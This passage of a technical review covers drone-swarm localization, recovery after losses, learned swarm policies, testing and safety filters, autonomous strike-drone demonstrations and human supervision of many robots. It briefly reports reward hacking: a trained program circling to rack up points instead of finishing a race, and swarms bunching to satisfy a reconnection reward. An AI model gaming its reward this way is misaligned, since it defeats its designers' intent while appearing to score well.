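| On two drones and three ground robots, among obstacles | 1.0 m/s | 16.1–16.3 cm |

The paper's main accuracy figure, an average error of 7.0 centimetres, comes from the eight recordings in which people walked around with the devices. On robots, the average error was almost twice as large. The robots' sensors were noisier, with a ranging error about three times that of the carried devices in clear view.

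The carried devices did slightly better among obstacles than without them, but people moved differently in the two sets of recordings, so a comparison within the obstacle recordings is more informative. There, the average error was 6.0 centimetres when the devices had a clear view and 7.4 centimetres when something blocked it.

Two people flew the drones by hand, and the ground robots followed a pre-planned circle. These tests therefore measured how well the robots could locate one another, but not whether a drone could steer using the resulting position estimates. Goudar and Schoellig's flights were a harder test because a bad estimate immediately produced a bad steering command.

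A drone's camera can also pick up reflections that look like neighbours. To detect these, Li and colleagues compare the angle between two lights with the angle calculated from the radio distances. If three drones form a triangle with equal sides, each should see the other two 60 degrees apart. If two lights appear 100 degrees apart, at least one must be false. The software keeps the largest set of mutually consistent sightings.

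In a simulation with ten devices, this filter kept 95% of the true sightings even when 90% of all sightings were false, and 97% of the sightings it kept were true. But the false sightings pointed in random directions, so they rarely agreed with one another. A large window that mirrors several drones at once could produce false sightings that agree more often. The filter also assumes that the radio distances are correct.

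Li and colleagues say the camera's limited field of view is a weakness because the drones have to keep each other in sight. They also haven't fully tested extreme orientations, where the radio's ranging errors might increase.

### Ultraviolet lights in the desert

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether infrared lights work outdoors. Vrba, Walter and colleagues (2025) write in *FIMD* that sunlight usually limits such systems to indoor use, and they cite the predecessor of CREPES-X as one example. Li and colleagues write that the predecessor worked reliably outdoors at long distances, but the errors in their table all come from indoor tests.

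Vrba and colleagues use ultraviolet lights instead. A filter in front of the camera blocks everything except a narrow ultraviolet band, so the lights stand out against a darker background. The software searches each image for a spot much brighter than every point on a small ring around it. Each drone's lights blink in their own sequence, which identifies the drone, and the software uses the pattern of lights to estimate where the drone is and which way it faces.

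Drones that must fly without messages can use cameras instead of broadcasting their positions. This needs no radio, so jamming can't interrupt it, and the drones don't have to share a channel as the group grows.

The images came from nine drones that flew over a desert at noon, between 2 and 15 metres apart. The cameras took 60 images a second and recorded almost 84,000, or about 23 minutes of footage. Vrba and colleagues could reliably detect the lights at these distances, but lights further away often blended into the background.

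A range of 15 metres is enough for a close formation but not for most of the simulated missions. In the search at sea, neighbours were up to 850 metres apart. Two drones flying towards each other at 25 metres per second each would close a 15-metre gap in 0.3 seconds.

The sun caused most of the difficulties that Vrba and colleagues describe. When it shines from behind a tree, glare around the branches can look like a set of lights, and reflections inside the lens can do the same. The software therefore locates the sun in each image and discards lights close to it. This removes false neighbours, but presumably also hides a real one approaching from the direction of the sun.

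The drones have to process these images on small computers while they fly. The new detection program ran five to eight times faster than the old one on the same processors, and it also worked on a simple microcontroller. Vrba and colleagues tested only the detection of the lights, so the desert flights give no position error to compare with the ten centimetres of the radio and infrared systems.

### When every drone loses its position

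Over flat sand or water, every drone in a group may lose GPS and visual tracking at once. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (Horyna, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case. Each drone still has a compass, a height sensor, inertial sensors and some way of seeing where its neighbours are, but it cannot measure its position or speed relative to the ground.

Each drone steers towards a point that it calculates from its neighbours' positions. If it has two neighbours, the point is a set distance from both (ten metres in the flights). There are two such points, one on either side of the line between the neighbours, and the drone chooses the nearer one. It also slows its movement relative to that point, so the drones end up flying at the same velocity.

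Horyna and colleagues tested this outdoors with three drones. The drones hovered on GPS until the researchers switched all three to the new method at the same moment. In the flight they describe, the group drifted 100 metres and reached seven metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. The drones stayed together and didn't collide.

The drones' own estimates showed them as nearly stationary, because each was close to the point its neighbours defined. No drone could detect and correct the common drift, as the theory predicts for a group without an anchor.

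Staying together prevents collisions within the group and keeps it ready to resume its mission once GPS returns. However, drifting 100 metres would be dangerous in a narrow valley or near an airport. Horyna and colleagues assume open space or a separate system that avoids obstacles.

The flight also depended on GPS more than the method's purpose suggests. The drones shared their GPS positions instead of sensing one another, calculated their relative positions from them, and added errors like those of a laser scanner. Horyna and colleagues did this to test the steering separately from the sensors' weaknesses and to avoid crashing expensive scanners. The result supports the steering method but can't show whether real sensors would have kept the neighbours in view. The method allows no communication between drones, so in real use each drone would need something like the ultraviolet cameras to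 locate its neighbours.

Two earlier projects by the same team, from 2022 and 2024, tested shared position or speed estimates with real swarms and onboard sensors. The 2024 project covered fast flight over ground with few visible features and used no explicit communication.

According to the paper's title, swarms adapt better than a single robot when localization fails. The evidence for this comes from simulation, because the researchers didn't want to risk crashing real drones. They simulated four drones ten times with the new method and ten times without it. The drones kept their formation and drifted more slowly with the method than without it, when they drifted in different directions and the distances between them grew exponentially. A group of eight drifted more slowly still, as expected from the theory of pooling.

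### Removing a drone in flight

All three drones in that flight kept working. In *Cooperative Circumnavigation for Multi-Quadrotor Systems via Onboard Sensing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated the failure of one drone while three quadrotors were circling a four-legged robot that an operator steered across open ground by remote control. The other two drones moved to opposite sides of the robot and kept tracking it.

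The drones could regroup without a new plan because each one adjusts its place on the circle according to the angles of the others until the group is evenly spread. Three drones settle 120 degrees apart. When one leaves, the remaining two move until they are 180 degrees apart. If both move equally, each shifts by only 30 degrees relative to the pattern.

Liu and colleagues couldn't measure how accurately the drones regrouped outdoors because they had no reference system there. They measured accuracy indoors, with two drones flying on opposite sides of a circle of two-metre radius. The drones flew at about 0.4 metres per second and completed each lap in 30 seconds. Their estimates of relative position were off by an average of 0.22 metres over ten trials, compared with 0.43 metres for an ordinary Kalman filter.

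The ordinary filter treats the drones' measured movements as exact. The measurements contain errors, so the filter's estimates lay consistently inside the true circle. The modified filter allows for those errors and removes part of this bias.

During these laps, the two drones stayed about four metres apart. They could still work out each other's direction because they flew in opposite directions as they circled the target, which provided the relative motion the method needs.

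The drones can also share what they see. In another indoor test, a box hid the target from one drone, which kept track of it using the other drone's sighting and the relative position of the two. This works only while at least one drone can see the target. A group of three can still track it if obstacles block the view of two. If one drone fails, the other two can regroup, but they cannot track the target if both their views are blocked.

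This flight supports the claim that a swarm can lose a member and close the gap, but it was a mild test, with one failure among three drones. Each survivor tracked its movement with its own camera, and neither depended on the lost drone as an anchor or radio relay. The drones all had the same task, so there was no unfinished work to reassign. Liu and colleagues don't explain how the survivors detected the failure.

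A drone that got stuck in the air but kept transmitting might have caused more trouble, as the robots with dead motors did in Bjerknes and Winfield's experiments. The other drones would have kept leaving room for it on the circle, even if it no longer detected the target.

Liu and colleagues write that researchers widely recognise the fault tolerance of drone groups, but that few studies have turned it into practical systems for places where drones may fail. This claim also helps justify their own project. Even with their flight, the physical evidence falls far short of simulations such as Horaira's, in which half the drones are lost at once.

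Li and colleagues tested CREPES-X with groups of two to five devices, which gives some idea of how having fewer devices affects position accuracy. No device failed during a run, so the results don't cover the moment when a device is lost.

| Devices | Carried by people, among obstacles | On drones and ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 cm | 13.7 cm |
| 4 | 6.8 cm | 22.1 cm |
| 3 | 7.2 cm | 16.1 cm |
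| 2 | 13.7 cm | 28.7 cm |

Reducing the number of carried devices from five to three made little difference to the error. With only two, the error nearly doubled, because no third device could help when an obstacle came between them. The robots' errors were less regular, and three robots were more accurate than four. Accuracy probably depends on where the remaining robots are and what they can see, as well as on how many there are.

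### Robots that send false reports

A faulty or captured robot can do more harm than a missing one if the others keep trusting it. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot Swarms Neutralize Harmful Byzantine Robots Using a Blockchain-Based Token Economy*, tested a defence with up to 24 ground robots. "Byzantine" describes members of a group that behave wrongly in arbitrary ways, whether through a fault or on purpose. The robots had to combine their sensor readings into a shared result, which Byzantine robots could distort.

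Each robot received digital tokens that it needed to take part in the group's decisions. The robots recorded these tokens in a blockchain, a ledger that many members keep copies of, so no single robot can rewrite it. A program stored in the ledger handed out tokens according to what each robot contributed. Harmful robots soon ran out of tokens and could no longer influence the result. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo also simulated more than 100 robots to study larger groups and longer runs.

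This goes further than discarding extreme values in each round, because a robot's past behavior affects what it can do next. It also makes posing as many robots less useful for a single transmitter, provided that new identities don't come with tokens. But if a scheme judges reports by how well they agree, an honest robot whose report differs from the others may still lose its tokens.

The defence uses computing power, storage and radio time, since the robots have to maintain the ledger together. They also need time to agree on each new entry. A ground robot can stand still while it waits, but a drone uses up its battery. If the radio network splits, the separate parts may record different histories and have to reconcile them when they reconnect.

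The experiment is therefore most relevant to slow decisions in a drone swarm, such as whether the group has searched an area or found a missing person. Collision avoidance needs positions that are no more than a fraction of a second old. A drone that broadcasts a false position could cause a crash long before it runs out of tokens, so its neighbours would also have to check its reports against their own distance measurements or camera images.

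## Swarms that learn: training, adaptation and testing

In most of the work described so far, engineers wrote the rules that the drones follow. A drone can also follow a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from observations that a computer obtains by training. Training can produce good responses to situations too varied for anyone to write rules for, such as the many ways a large swarm can break apart. But engineers can't tell what a learned policy will do by reading its parameters, so they have to test it. If the policy keeps changing, the test results go out of date.

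### What "self-learning" can mean

Often, all learning happens before take-off. Engineers train a policy on a computer, freeze its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and copy it to the drones. A frozen policy still reacts to events, but it always gives the same command for the same observation. The policy of Lin and colleagues, which reconnects a simulated swarm after heavy losses, works this way.

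Parameters can also change during a mission. In *Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a model of how drones should move after a loss. When drones are lost, a ground station adjusts the model to that loss and sends the new parameters to the survivors.

Finally, units in the field can retrain a model on data they have collected and share the result. The Swedish company Scaleout sells software for this, based on federated learning. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) describes federated learning as a way for several users to train a model together without collecting their raw data in one place. Footage from one unit may change how another unit's drones behave the next day.

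### How a group learns a shared policy

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a group by trial and error, almost always in simulation. The program scores what the drones do with a number called the reward, and training makes actions that lead to high scores more likely. The usual goal is to make this sum as large as possible on average:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at time step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for a little over a third of its value.

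Lin and colleagues trained their policy on swarms of 20 simulated drones, with 32 simulations running side by side. In each simulation, the program destroys some drones so that the network splits. Each survivor then observes up to eight working neighbours, the last positions of up to three failed ones, and an agreed meeting point. All survivors run the same policy, which turns these observations into a speed and direction. The program adds some random variation so that the drones try different actions.

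A second network, called the critic, uses information about the whole swarm to estimate how much reward each drone will get. The program makes actions more likely if they led to a better result than this estimate, and less likely if they led to a worse one. It repeats this for 1,000 rounds.

Engineers then discard the critic and copy only the policy to the drones. This approach is called centralized training with decentralized execution. A simulator already has complete information about every drone, so engineers can easily use it in training, and the policy runs without it.

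One difficulty is that all the drones are learning at once. A drone may learn to pass its neighbour on the left just as the neighbour learns to move left. Another is deciding which drone deserves credit for a group result. Suppose three drones search ten strips. Drone A searches six, B four, and C circles over ground that A has already covered. If each drone receives the group's score of ten, this run reinforces C's circling as much as A's searching. The error averages out over thousands of runs, but this takes longer in larger groups.

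One remedy is to score each drone by how much worse the group would have done without it. A then gets six points, B four and C none. But this method can fail to credit work that drones duplicate. If A and B both search the same four strips and A searches two more, the group has searched six. Without B, it would still have searched six, so B gets nothing. Without A, it would have searched four, so A gets only two. Neither drone gets credit for the four shared strips, and both may learn to skip them.

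Lin and colleagues faced a related problem. The drones succeed only when the last piece of the network reconnects, perhaps hundreds of steps after the loss. Until then, a drone flying in a useful direction gets almost the same feedback as one flying the wrong way. Lin's team therefore ran several existing recovery methods on each simulated loss and kept the fastest solution as an example. They trained another neural network to tell the example movements from the policy's own, and gave the policy a small reward at every step for movements that resembled the examples.

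They also scaled the bonus for fast recovery to the time the example needed. A swarm that has split badly takes much longer to reconnect, so a fixed time penalty would punish it for having a harder task. In tests with 500 drones, removing the scaled bonus lowered the share of swarms that reconnected by 61 percentage points. Removing the imitation reward lowered that share by less than one point, although recovery took 20 seconds longer.

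### Rewards that a group can satisfy in the wrong way

Suppose a designer wants six drones to search sixty strips and stay in radio contact. The reward is one point for every strip searched, plus one point per second for every pair of drones in contact. Six drones form 15 pairs, so hovering together over the launch site for ten minutes earns 9,000 points. If they search all sixty strips in the same time but only ten pairs stay in contact, they earn 6,060. Training will favour hovering, because contact earns far more points relative to searching than the designer intended.

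In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to collect as many points as possible in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race.

Learned recovery methods for swarms have a similar weakness. If the only goal is to reconnect the network quickly, the drones can do so by bunching together, leaving most of the area they were watching uncovered. Jiao and colleagues compared several methods on 5,000 simulated losses in swarms of up to 400 drones. They scored how evenly the survivors were spread afterwards, with 1 as the most even.

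| Method | Swarms not reconnected | Average steps | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues' method | 0 | 681 | 0.99 |
| GDR-TS (learned) | 69 | 1,046 | 0.68 |
| CR-MGC with prior training (learned) | 37 | 1,824 | 0.39 |
| CEN (geometric rule) | 0 | 1,017 | 0.35 |

Besides the goal, the way the networks process information is part of the explanation. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Level Damage-Aware Graph Learning for Resilient UAV Swarm Networks* that such methods combine information from each drone's neighbours. Drones with many neighbours therefore have the most influence, and the others gather around them. The paper's method instead links each survivor to destroyed drones, which draws the survivors towards the gaps. It assumes that a satellite broadcasts every drone's position.

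Jiao and colleagues address the bunching through the training goal, which has eight weighted terms. One term pulls the separate pieces together, and two others penalise crowding. The designers have to choose the weights, which range from 2 to 10,000. A high spread score doesn't mean that the survivors cover the original area. One example has 28 survivors in a square with sides of two kilometres. If they were spread evenly, they would be almost 380 metres apart, but their radios reach only 120 metres, so a connected group of that size can't cover the square.

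### Learned recovery after losses

Lin and colleagues trained on 20 drones and then used the same frozen policy on swarms of up to 500. The policy transfers because each drone considers a limited number of neighbours, so its observations look much the same in a large swarm as in a small one. The program destroyed between 5% and 95% of the drones, and the researchers tried 50 cases for each combination of swarm size and damage. These are the averages for swarms of 100, 200 and 500 drones:

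| Method | Swarms reconnected | Average time | Collisions per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' policy | 100% | 20.1 s | 0.16 |
| DEMD (learned, with a map of the whole swarm) | 99.0% | 26.6 s | 0.96 |
| Every drone flies to the meeting point | 99.8% | 28.9 s | 1.17 |
| SIDR (hand-written rules) | 47.2% | 49.4 s | 0.13 |

Simply flying to the meeting point worked almost every time, so the learned policy's main advantages are that it is faster and causes about a seventh as many collisions. Its rate of 0.16 collisions per drone would still be high in real flight, although many of these would be near misses, because the simulation counts a collision whenever two drones come within ten metres of each other. The training penalises close approaches but doesn't forbid them, so the policy can still bring drones close together when that speeds up recovery.

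The policy also depends heavily on information that a damaged swarm may not have. Without the failed drones' last positions, the share of 500-drone swarms that reconnected fell by 43 percentage points, and without the meeting point it fell by 64. For 100-drone swarms, the drops were only 4 and 13 points, so testing only small swarms would have greatly understated this dependence.

Inaccurate positions did less harm than missing ones. When all the positions the drones used had typical errors of ten metres, 99.8% of the swarms still reconnected, and recovery took about three seconds longer. However, these figures measure only reconnection, and a ten-metre error is as large as the distance at which the simulation counts a collision.

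In Jiao and colleagues' method, the ground station infers which drones have failed from the survivors' reports. Each survivor that loses contact with a neighbour sends the ground station that neighbour's identity number. The ground station marks the reported drones as failed on a map of the network from before the loss. It then marks any neighbour of a failed drone that hasn't sent a report, and repeats this until it reaches drones that have. The idea is that a working drone next to a failed one would have noticed the loss and reported it.

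This works only if every report arrives, as Jiao and colleagues assume. Suppose seven drones fly in a row and drone 4 crashes. Drones 3 and 5 both report the loss, but the report from drone 5 doesn't get through. The ground station receives nothing from drone 5, so it marks that drone as failed. It also marks drones 6 and 7, which sent no reports because they lost no neighbour, and so removes three working drones from the plan because of one lost message.

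The ground station next adjusts the model by trying movements in a virtual copy of the damaged swarm. This took 18 seconds on average for the large swarms, or 11 seconds when the researchers had prepared starting parameters for each possible number of survivors. They used a powerful desktop graphics card, which a field station might not have. The ground station then sends the adjusted parameters to the drones, which calculate their own movements.

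All 8,000 simulated swarms reconnected, including 3,000 smaller ones. The drones moved at only one metre per second, so if a step lasts one second, the large swarms took more than 11 minutes on average to recover. The method also needs a working link between the ground station and every survivor, even though the survivors have lost their links to one another. This combination is plausible after a series of collisions but much less so under jamming.

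*Resilient Topology-Aware Coordination for Dynamic 3D UAV Networks under Node Failure* (Lai, 2026) simulated four drones serving as flying mobile-phone masts for people on the ground. After one drone failed, the other three restored more than 90% of the previous coverage within 15 time steps.

Lai trained the policy with the neighbours' data in a random order each time. Otherwise, the policy might learn that the second set of numbers always belongs to the drone on the left, and react badly when that drone disappears. In dense cities, the three surviving drones shared the service among users more fairly than the original four, because their signals interfered less. Like Jiao and colleagues, Lai assumes that a ground station can always reach every drone.

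### From simulation to real flight

All these recoveries were simulated, but learned policies have also flown on real drones. In 2024, researchers at the University of Southern California trained a policy in simulation and copied it unchanged to small quadrotors. It steered up to 32 drones at an obstacle density of 80% in simulation, and up to eight at a density of 20% in real flights.

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in 2025 that several real drones with a learned policy could coordinate without a central planner or messages between them. The policy ran on a 21-dollar computer. A single drone using the same approach flew through a forest at up to 20 metres per second.

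Both projects used policies that engineers had trained before the flight, and both tested how drones navigate and avoid collisions. These skills are easier to learn than recovery in one respect, because a drone gets feedback on a near miss within a second or two, while it may take minutes to find out whether the whole swarm has reconnected.

### What Scaleout's trials showed

The best-known recent claims about learning drones concern the company Scaleout. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, an attack drone from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors used Scaleout's software in a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, detected and located possible targets, and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320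 seconds, and the drone did all the computing on board.

People had set the limits of the mission beforehand, including the type of vehicle to attack. A person pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by to take over. The drone also relied on a map that people had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). The software therefore chose one object from those it found, using priorities that people had given it. In the terms used earlier for supervision, this was close to a human veto as long as the pilot had a working link, though Tom's Hardware describes the mission as not needing one.

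Nothing in that account suggests that the drone learned during the flight. It used a trained recognition model. It also flew alone, so the demonstration is not evidence about swarms. Scaleout describes a test over snow in Karlskoga, Sweden, at −18 °C, where the target types included launcher, command and radar vehicles. That account also concerns a single drone, and it comes from the company itself.

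A different test, with the Swedish Air Force, did involve learning. Scaleout described it in June. It used two computers on the ground, one at an air base and one in a laboratory in Uppsala. The testers weakened the laboratory computer's connection, then cut it. Tom's Hardware reports that the computer kept detecting objects and doing "active learning" while offline, and sent its stored results when the connection returned. Active learning usually means that software picks out the most informative new images for training. The test shows that this can continue without a connection, but not that the model got better at recognising objects.

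In the full system, many units contribute to one model. In its entry with the Swedish defence industry association, SOFF, Scaleout explains that models train on each unit's own data and send back only the changes to their parameters. A simple way to combine them is a weighted average. If one unit has trained on 300 images and arrived at 0.8 for a parameter, and another has trained on 100 images and arrived at 0.4, the shared value is

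(300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.7

Errors can spread in the same way. If the larger unit has mislabelled its images, the mistake changes the shared parameter, and every drone that receives the update may misidentify the same object. This is a common-cause failure, which spare drones can't fix.

TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* describes retraining on computers kept with a platoon or company, which send new versions of the model to the front when they can. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, gives the example of a model trained in a desert that works badly in a city. He wants to release several new versions within a single day or operation. The hardware supplier Oracle writes that local command centres in a NATO-backed project continued to combine updates while cut off from central command. This keeps the system useful under jamming, but centres that train separately will end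 up with different models.

### Why testing a learning swarm is hard

Even with a frozen policy, a group of drones can enter more states than anyone can test. Suppose each of ten drones can be in one of five modes, such as searching, relaying messages, avoiding an obstacle, returning or failed. The group has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible combinations of modes. Simulating each for one minute, one after the other, would take more than 18 years.

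It matters which drone is in each mode, because losing one that links two halves of the network is very different from losing one at the edge. If the drones were interchangeable, only the number in each mode would matter, and there would be just 1,001 combinations. The order of events, the wind and the drones' positions also matter, so even ten million tests would cover only a small part of what can happen.

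Testers therefore run a sample of cases and estimate the failure rate statistically. If about 3,000 randomly chosen flights all succeed, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. At five minutes each, those flights take 250 hours. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in the test. For example, when Horaira tuned his simulated swarms only for milder conditions, they never formed one of their training shapes in the hardest conditions.

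The figure may no longer hold after retraining, because the flights tested a different model. A company that released three versions a day and repeated all the tests for each would need 750 hours of flying a day, so most of the testing would have to be in simulation.

By the same calculation, the 8,000 successful recoveries in Jiao and colleagues' simulations mean that the failure rate for losses of that kind should be below about one in 2,700. But the ground station adjusts the parameters after every loss, so the drones will fly with parameters that no one has tested. The simulations are therefore evidence that the adjustment method works, provided that future losses resemble the simulated ones.

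### Frozen versions, restricted updates and safety filters

The simplest remedy is to freeze a version of the model, test it, and use only that version until another has passed the same tests. Scaleout offers a registry that numbers model versions and controls their release, and its entry with SOFF mentions a permanent record for audits. Investigators can use these tools to find out which model a drone was using, but not whether that model was good enough.

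Freezing also works only if every drone has the same version. If the link fails after a new version has reached only six of ten drones, the group runs a mixture of versions that may be untested. Two versions can be distributed across ten drones in 1,024 ways. Scaleout also offers models adapted to each unit, which would create such mixtures on purpose. A cautious operator would have the drones store the update and switch together after landing.

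In a less strict approach, engineers may let the software change only a few parameters within fixed limits and test its behaviour across that range. This is practical for something like a steering correction, where a small change in a parameter has a small effect. But in a neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, such as Lin and colleagues' policy with 723,000, small changes can add up to a large change in behaviour.

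Engineers can also require each update to pass a fixed set of tests, but an average score may hide a serious loss. Suppose a recognition model identifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, including 48 of 50 ambulances. After an update, it identifies 930, but only 40 of the ambulances. It now misses ten ambulances instead of two, despite its higher overall score. To prevent this, engineers need to set a separate limit for each type of error that people consider unacceptable.

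A safety filter leaves the policy alone and checks its commands. Suppose two drones must stay at least ten metres apart. At a distance of *d* metres, the filter limits the speed at which they approach each other to

*v* ≤ 0.5 × (*d* − 10)

in metres per second. At 30 metres, they may approach at ten metres per second, and at 14 metres only at two. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter reduces it. Because the limit falls to zero at ten metres, drones that obey it never come closer than that. Control engineers call a rule of this kind a control barrier function. It can give a mathematical guarantee even when nobody understands the policy behind it.

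The guarantee holds only if the drones can brake hard enough, which in this example means at up to five metres per second squared. They also need accurate distances. If the measured distance is six metres too long, the filter stops them four metres apart instead of ten, so the limit must include a margin for measurement error. Both drones must also obey the rule. If a neighbour keeps coming because of a software fault, a drone that only slows down won't get out of its way.

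Even when these conditions are met, a filter that prevents collisions can also stop the mission. Two drones that meet head-on may both stop and block each other indefinitely. In a crowd, avoiding one neighbour may bring a drone too close to another, leaving it with no permitted command. Quadrotors can hover while the software searches for a safe route, but fixed-wing drones have to keep moving. Testers need to examine the policy and the filter together, because the filter changes how the whole group moves.

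Filters can also keep drones inside an area on a map, as long as drift hasn't made their estimates of absolute position too inaccurate. But a filter can't correct a mistaken identification. If a recognition model labels a tractor inside the permitted area as an armoured vehicle, and armoured vehicles are permitted targets, the attack would pass every check.

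## Studies of people supervising many drones

A person in charge of a swarm sets its goal, boundaries and priorities, and the software works out which drone flies where. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists what someone has to know to bring a robot swarm to a target in time, including the target's position, the number of robots near it and the time left. Most of the items concern the group or the task rather than any one robot.

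When one drone gets stuck, the supervisor has to understand the problem, solve it, and then find out what the other drones have done in the meantime. Much of the research is about how many such interruptions a person can handle.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can control. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work alone and how long a person needs to attend to it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula as

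fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can fly unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to correct it. If a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can handle, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While the first drone flies unattended, the operator can give four others 15 seconds each.

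With five drones, this operator is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four 80%, so three is a more realistic limit.

The formula also assumes that drones need attention one at a time. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, queueing theory gives an average wait of 19 seconds with five drones, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to interaction time, which lowers the estimate to 60/(15 + 19) + 1, or about 2.8 drones.

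A drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell studied people who supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Including all waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems caused most of the delay. The prediction was still 36% lower when the software was highly automated and people only had to deal with exceptions.

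All these estimates treat the drones as independent. In a swarm, one order can direct twenty drones, so the group may need less attention than twenty separate aircraft. But if jamming stops five drones at once and each needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits a minute. Neglect time also loses its meaning when drones rely on one another. A drone that serves as the group's only anchor may need help immediately, because its position error spreads to the rest.

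### Pilots with five, ten and fifteen drones

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. Each pilot wore a headset that showed the city and the drones as a three-dimensional miniature. The drones planned their own routes, but a drone that lost GPS usually stopped and waited for the pilot.

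Three times in each seven-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why. They scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
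| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots kept a fairly good picture of the mission as the fleet grew, but lost track of individual drones somewhere between five and ten. In earlier trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. (The 263 seconds run from one intervention to the next, so the ratio doesn't need one added to it.) On these figures, five drones keep a pilot busy 47% of the time and ten drones 94%, while fifteen need more time than the pilot has. The 70% rule would put the limit at about seven drones, roughly where pilots lost track of individual drones.

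The average was 25 seconds, but times varied widely by task. Launching a recharged drone took about five seconds, flying one out of trouble by hand took 38, and planning a new route took 51. The experiment spread GPS faults over the session. If all fifteen drones instead lost GPS together and each needed 38 seconds, the last would wait almost nine minutes for help.

The number of points inspected per drone may have fallen because few points were left to inspect, rather than because the pilots were overloaded. The buildings had 532 inspection points, and fifteen drones covered about 480 of them. All of these averages are imprecise because only six pilots took part.

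The pilots also worked differently as the number of drones grew. With five, they rerouted some to finish small buildings first, but with fifteen they mostly responded to alerts and left everything else to the software. Relying on alerts is a sensible way to cope, but the pilot then learns only about problems the software can detect. One pilot called five drones comfortable and ten a stretch, and would supervise fifteen only in a simulator.

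### When the swarm shrinks or grows

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) found in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that a supervisor's job may not feel easier straight away when a swarm loses drones. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers reported its colour and rated their workload.

In the first study, swarms of 4 to 20 drones grew or shrank by two from one clip to the next. After a decrease, viewers tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than when the number stayed the same. After an increase, they rated it the same or lower. In a second study, with changes of 4 to 16 drones, these effects disappeared when the change was large, but viewers were less accurate after a large increase.

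Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could use large changes to "shock" operators out of the lingering workload. That seems unwise for increases, given the loss of accuracy. The experiment tested only observation, so viewers had no drones to control and no work to reassign. Real software could also often report a missing drone by itself.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known test with real machines comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA. According to *GURU* (2026), OFFSET considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

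Researchers studied two commanders at an army training town in November 2021. Both had been on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system. Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset, could not see the robots directly, and had to find and secure an important target. Printed tags stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and clues, so the robots only had to read the tags to identify them.

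The commander could start parts of a prepared plan or give a new order, such as to survey a building. A central program called the dispatcher then chose suitable robots nearby and translated the order into instructions for them. The commander could also pick the robots individually, which took longer.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these data to estimate the commander's workload, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that level, although Adams and colleagues give the figure as 3.2%.

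Overload was more common when the team was under pressure. On a day with distinguished visitors, the commander had to keep as many robots moving as possible for 35 minutes, and 16% of the estimates indicated overload. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, while the team was restarting faulty software and the commander was trying to give orders to simulated robots, so technical faults can apparently be as demanding as a large swarm.

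The measured shifts with one commander used at most 93 real robots, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. Four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots. The team had 140 real robots ready for its last shift, but two commanders shared that shift.

The workload estimates are also less reliable than they look. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average value for visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The results therefore couldn't show moments of visual overload, although one commander considered visual work the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed much of the time, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress seems to have raised some estimates.

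The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for danger, and ran the dispatcher. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, describes five human roles. That team's commander followed the situation but didn't direct the swarm. An operator turned the plan into orders, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and individual robots.

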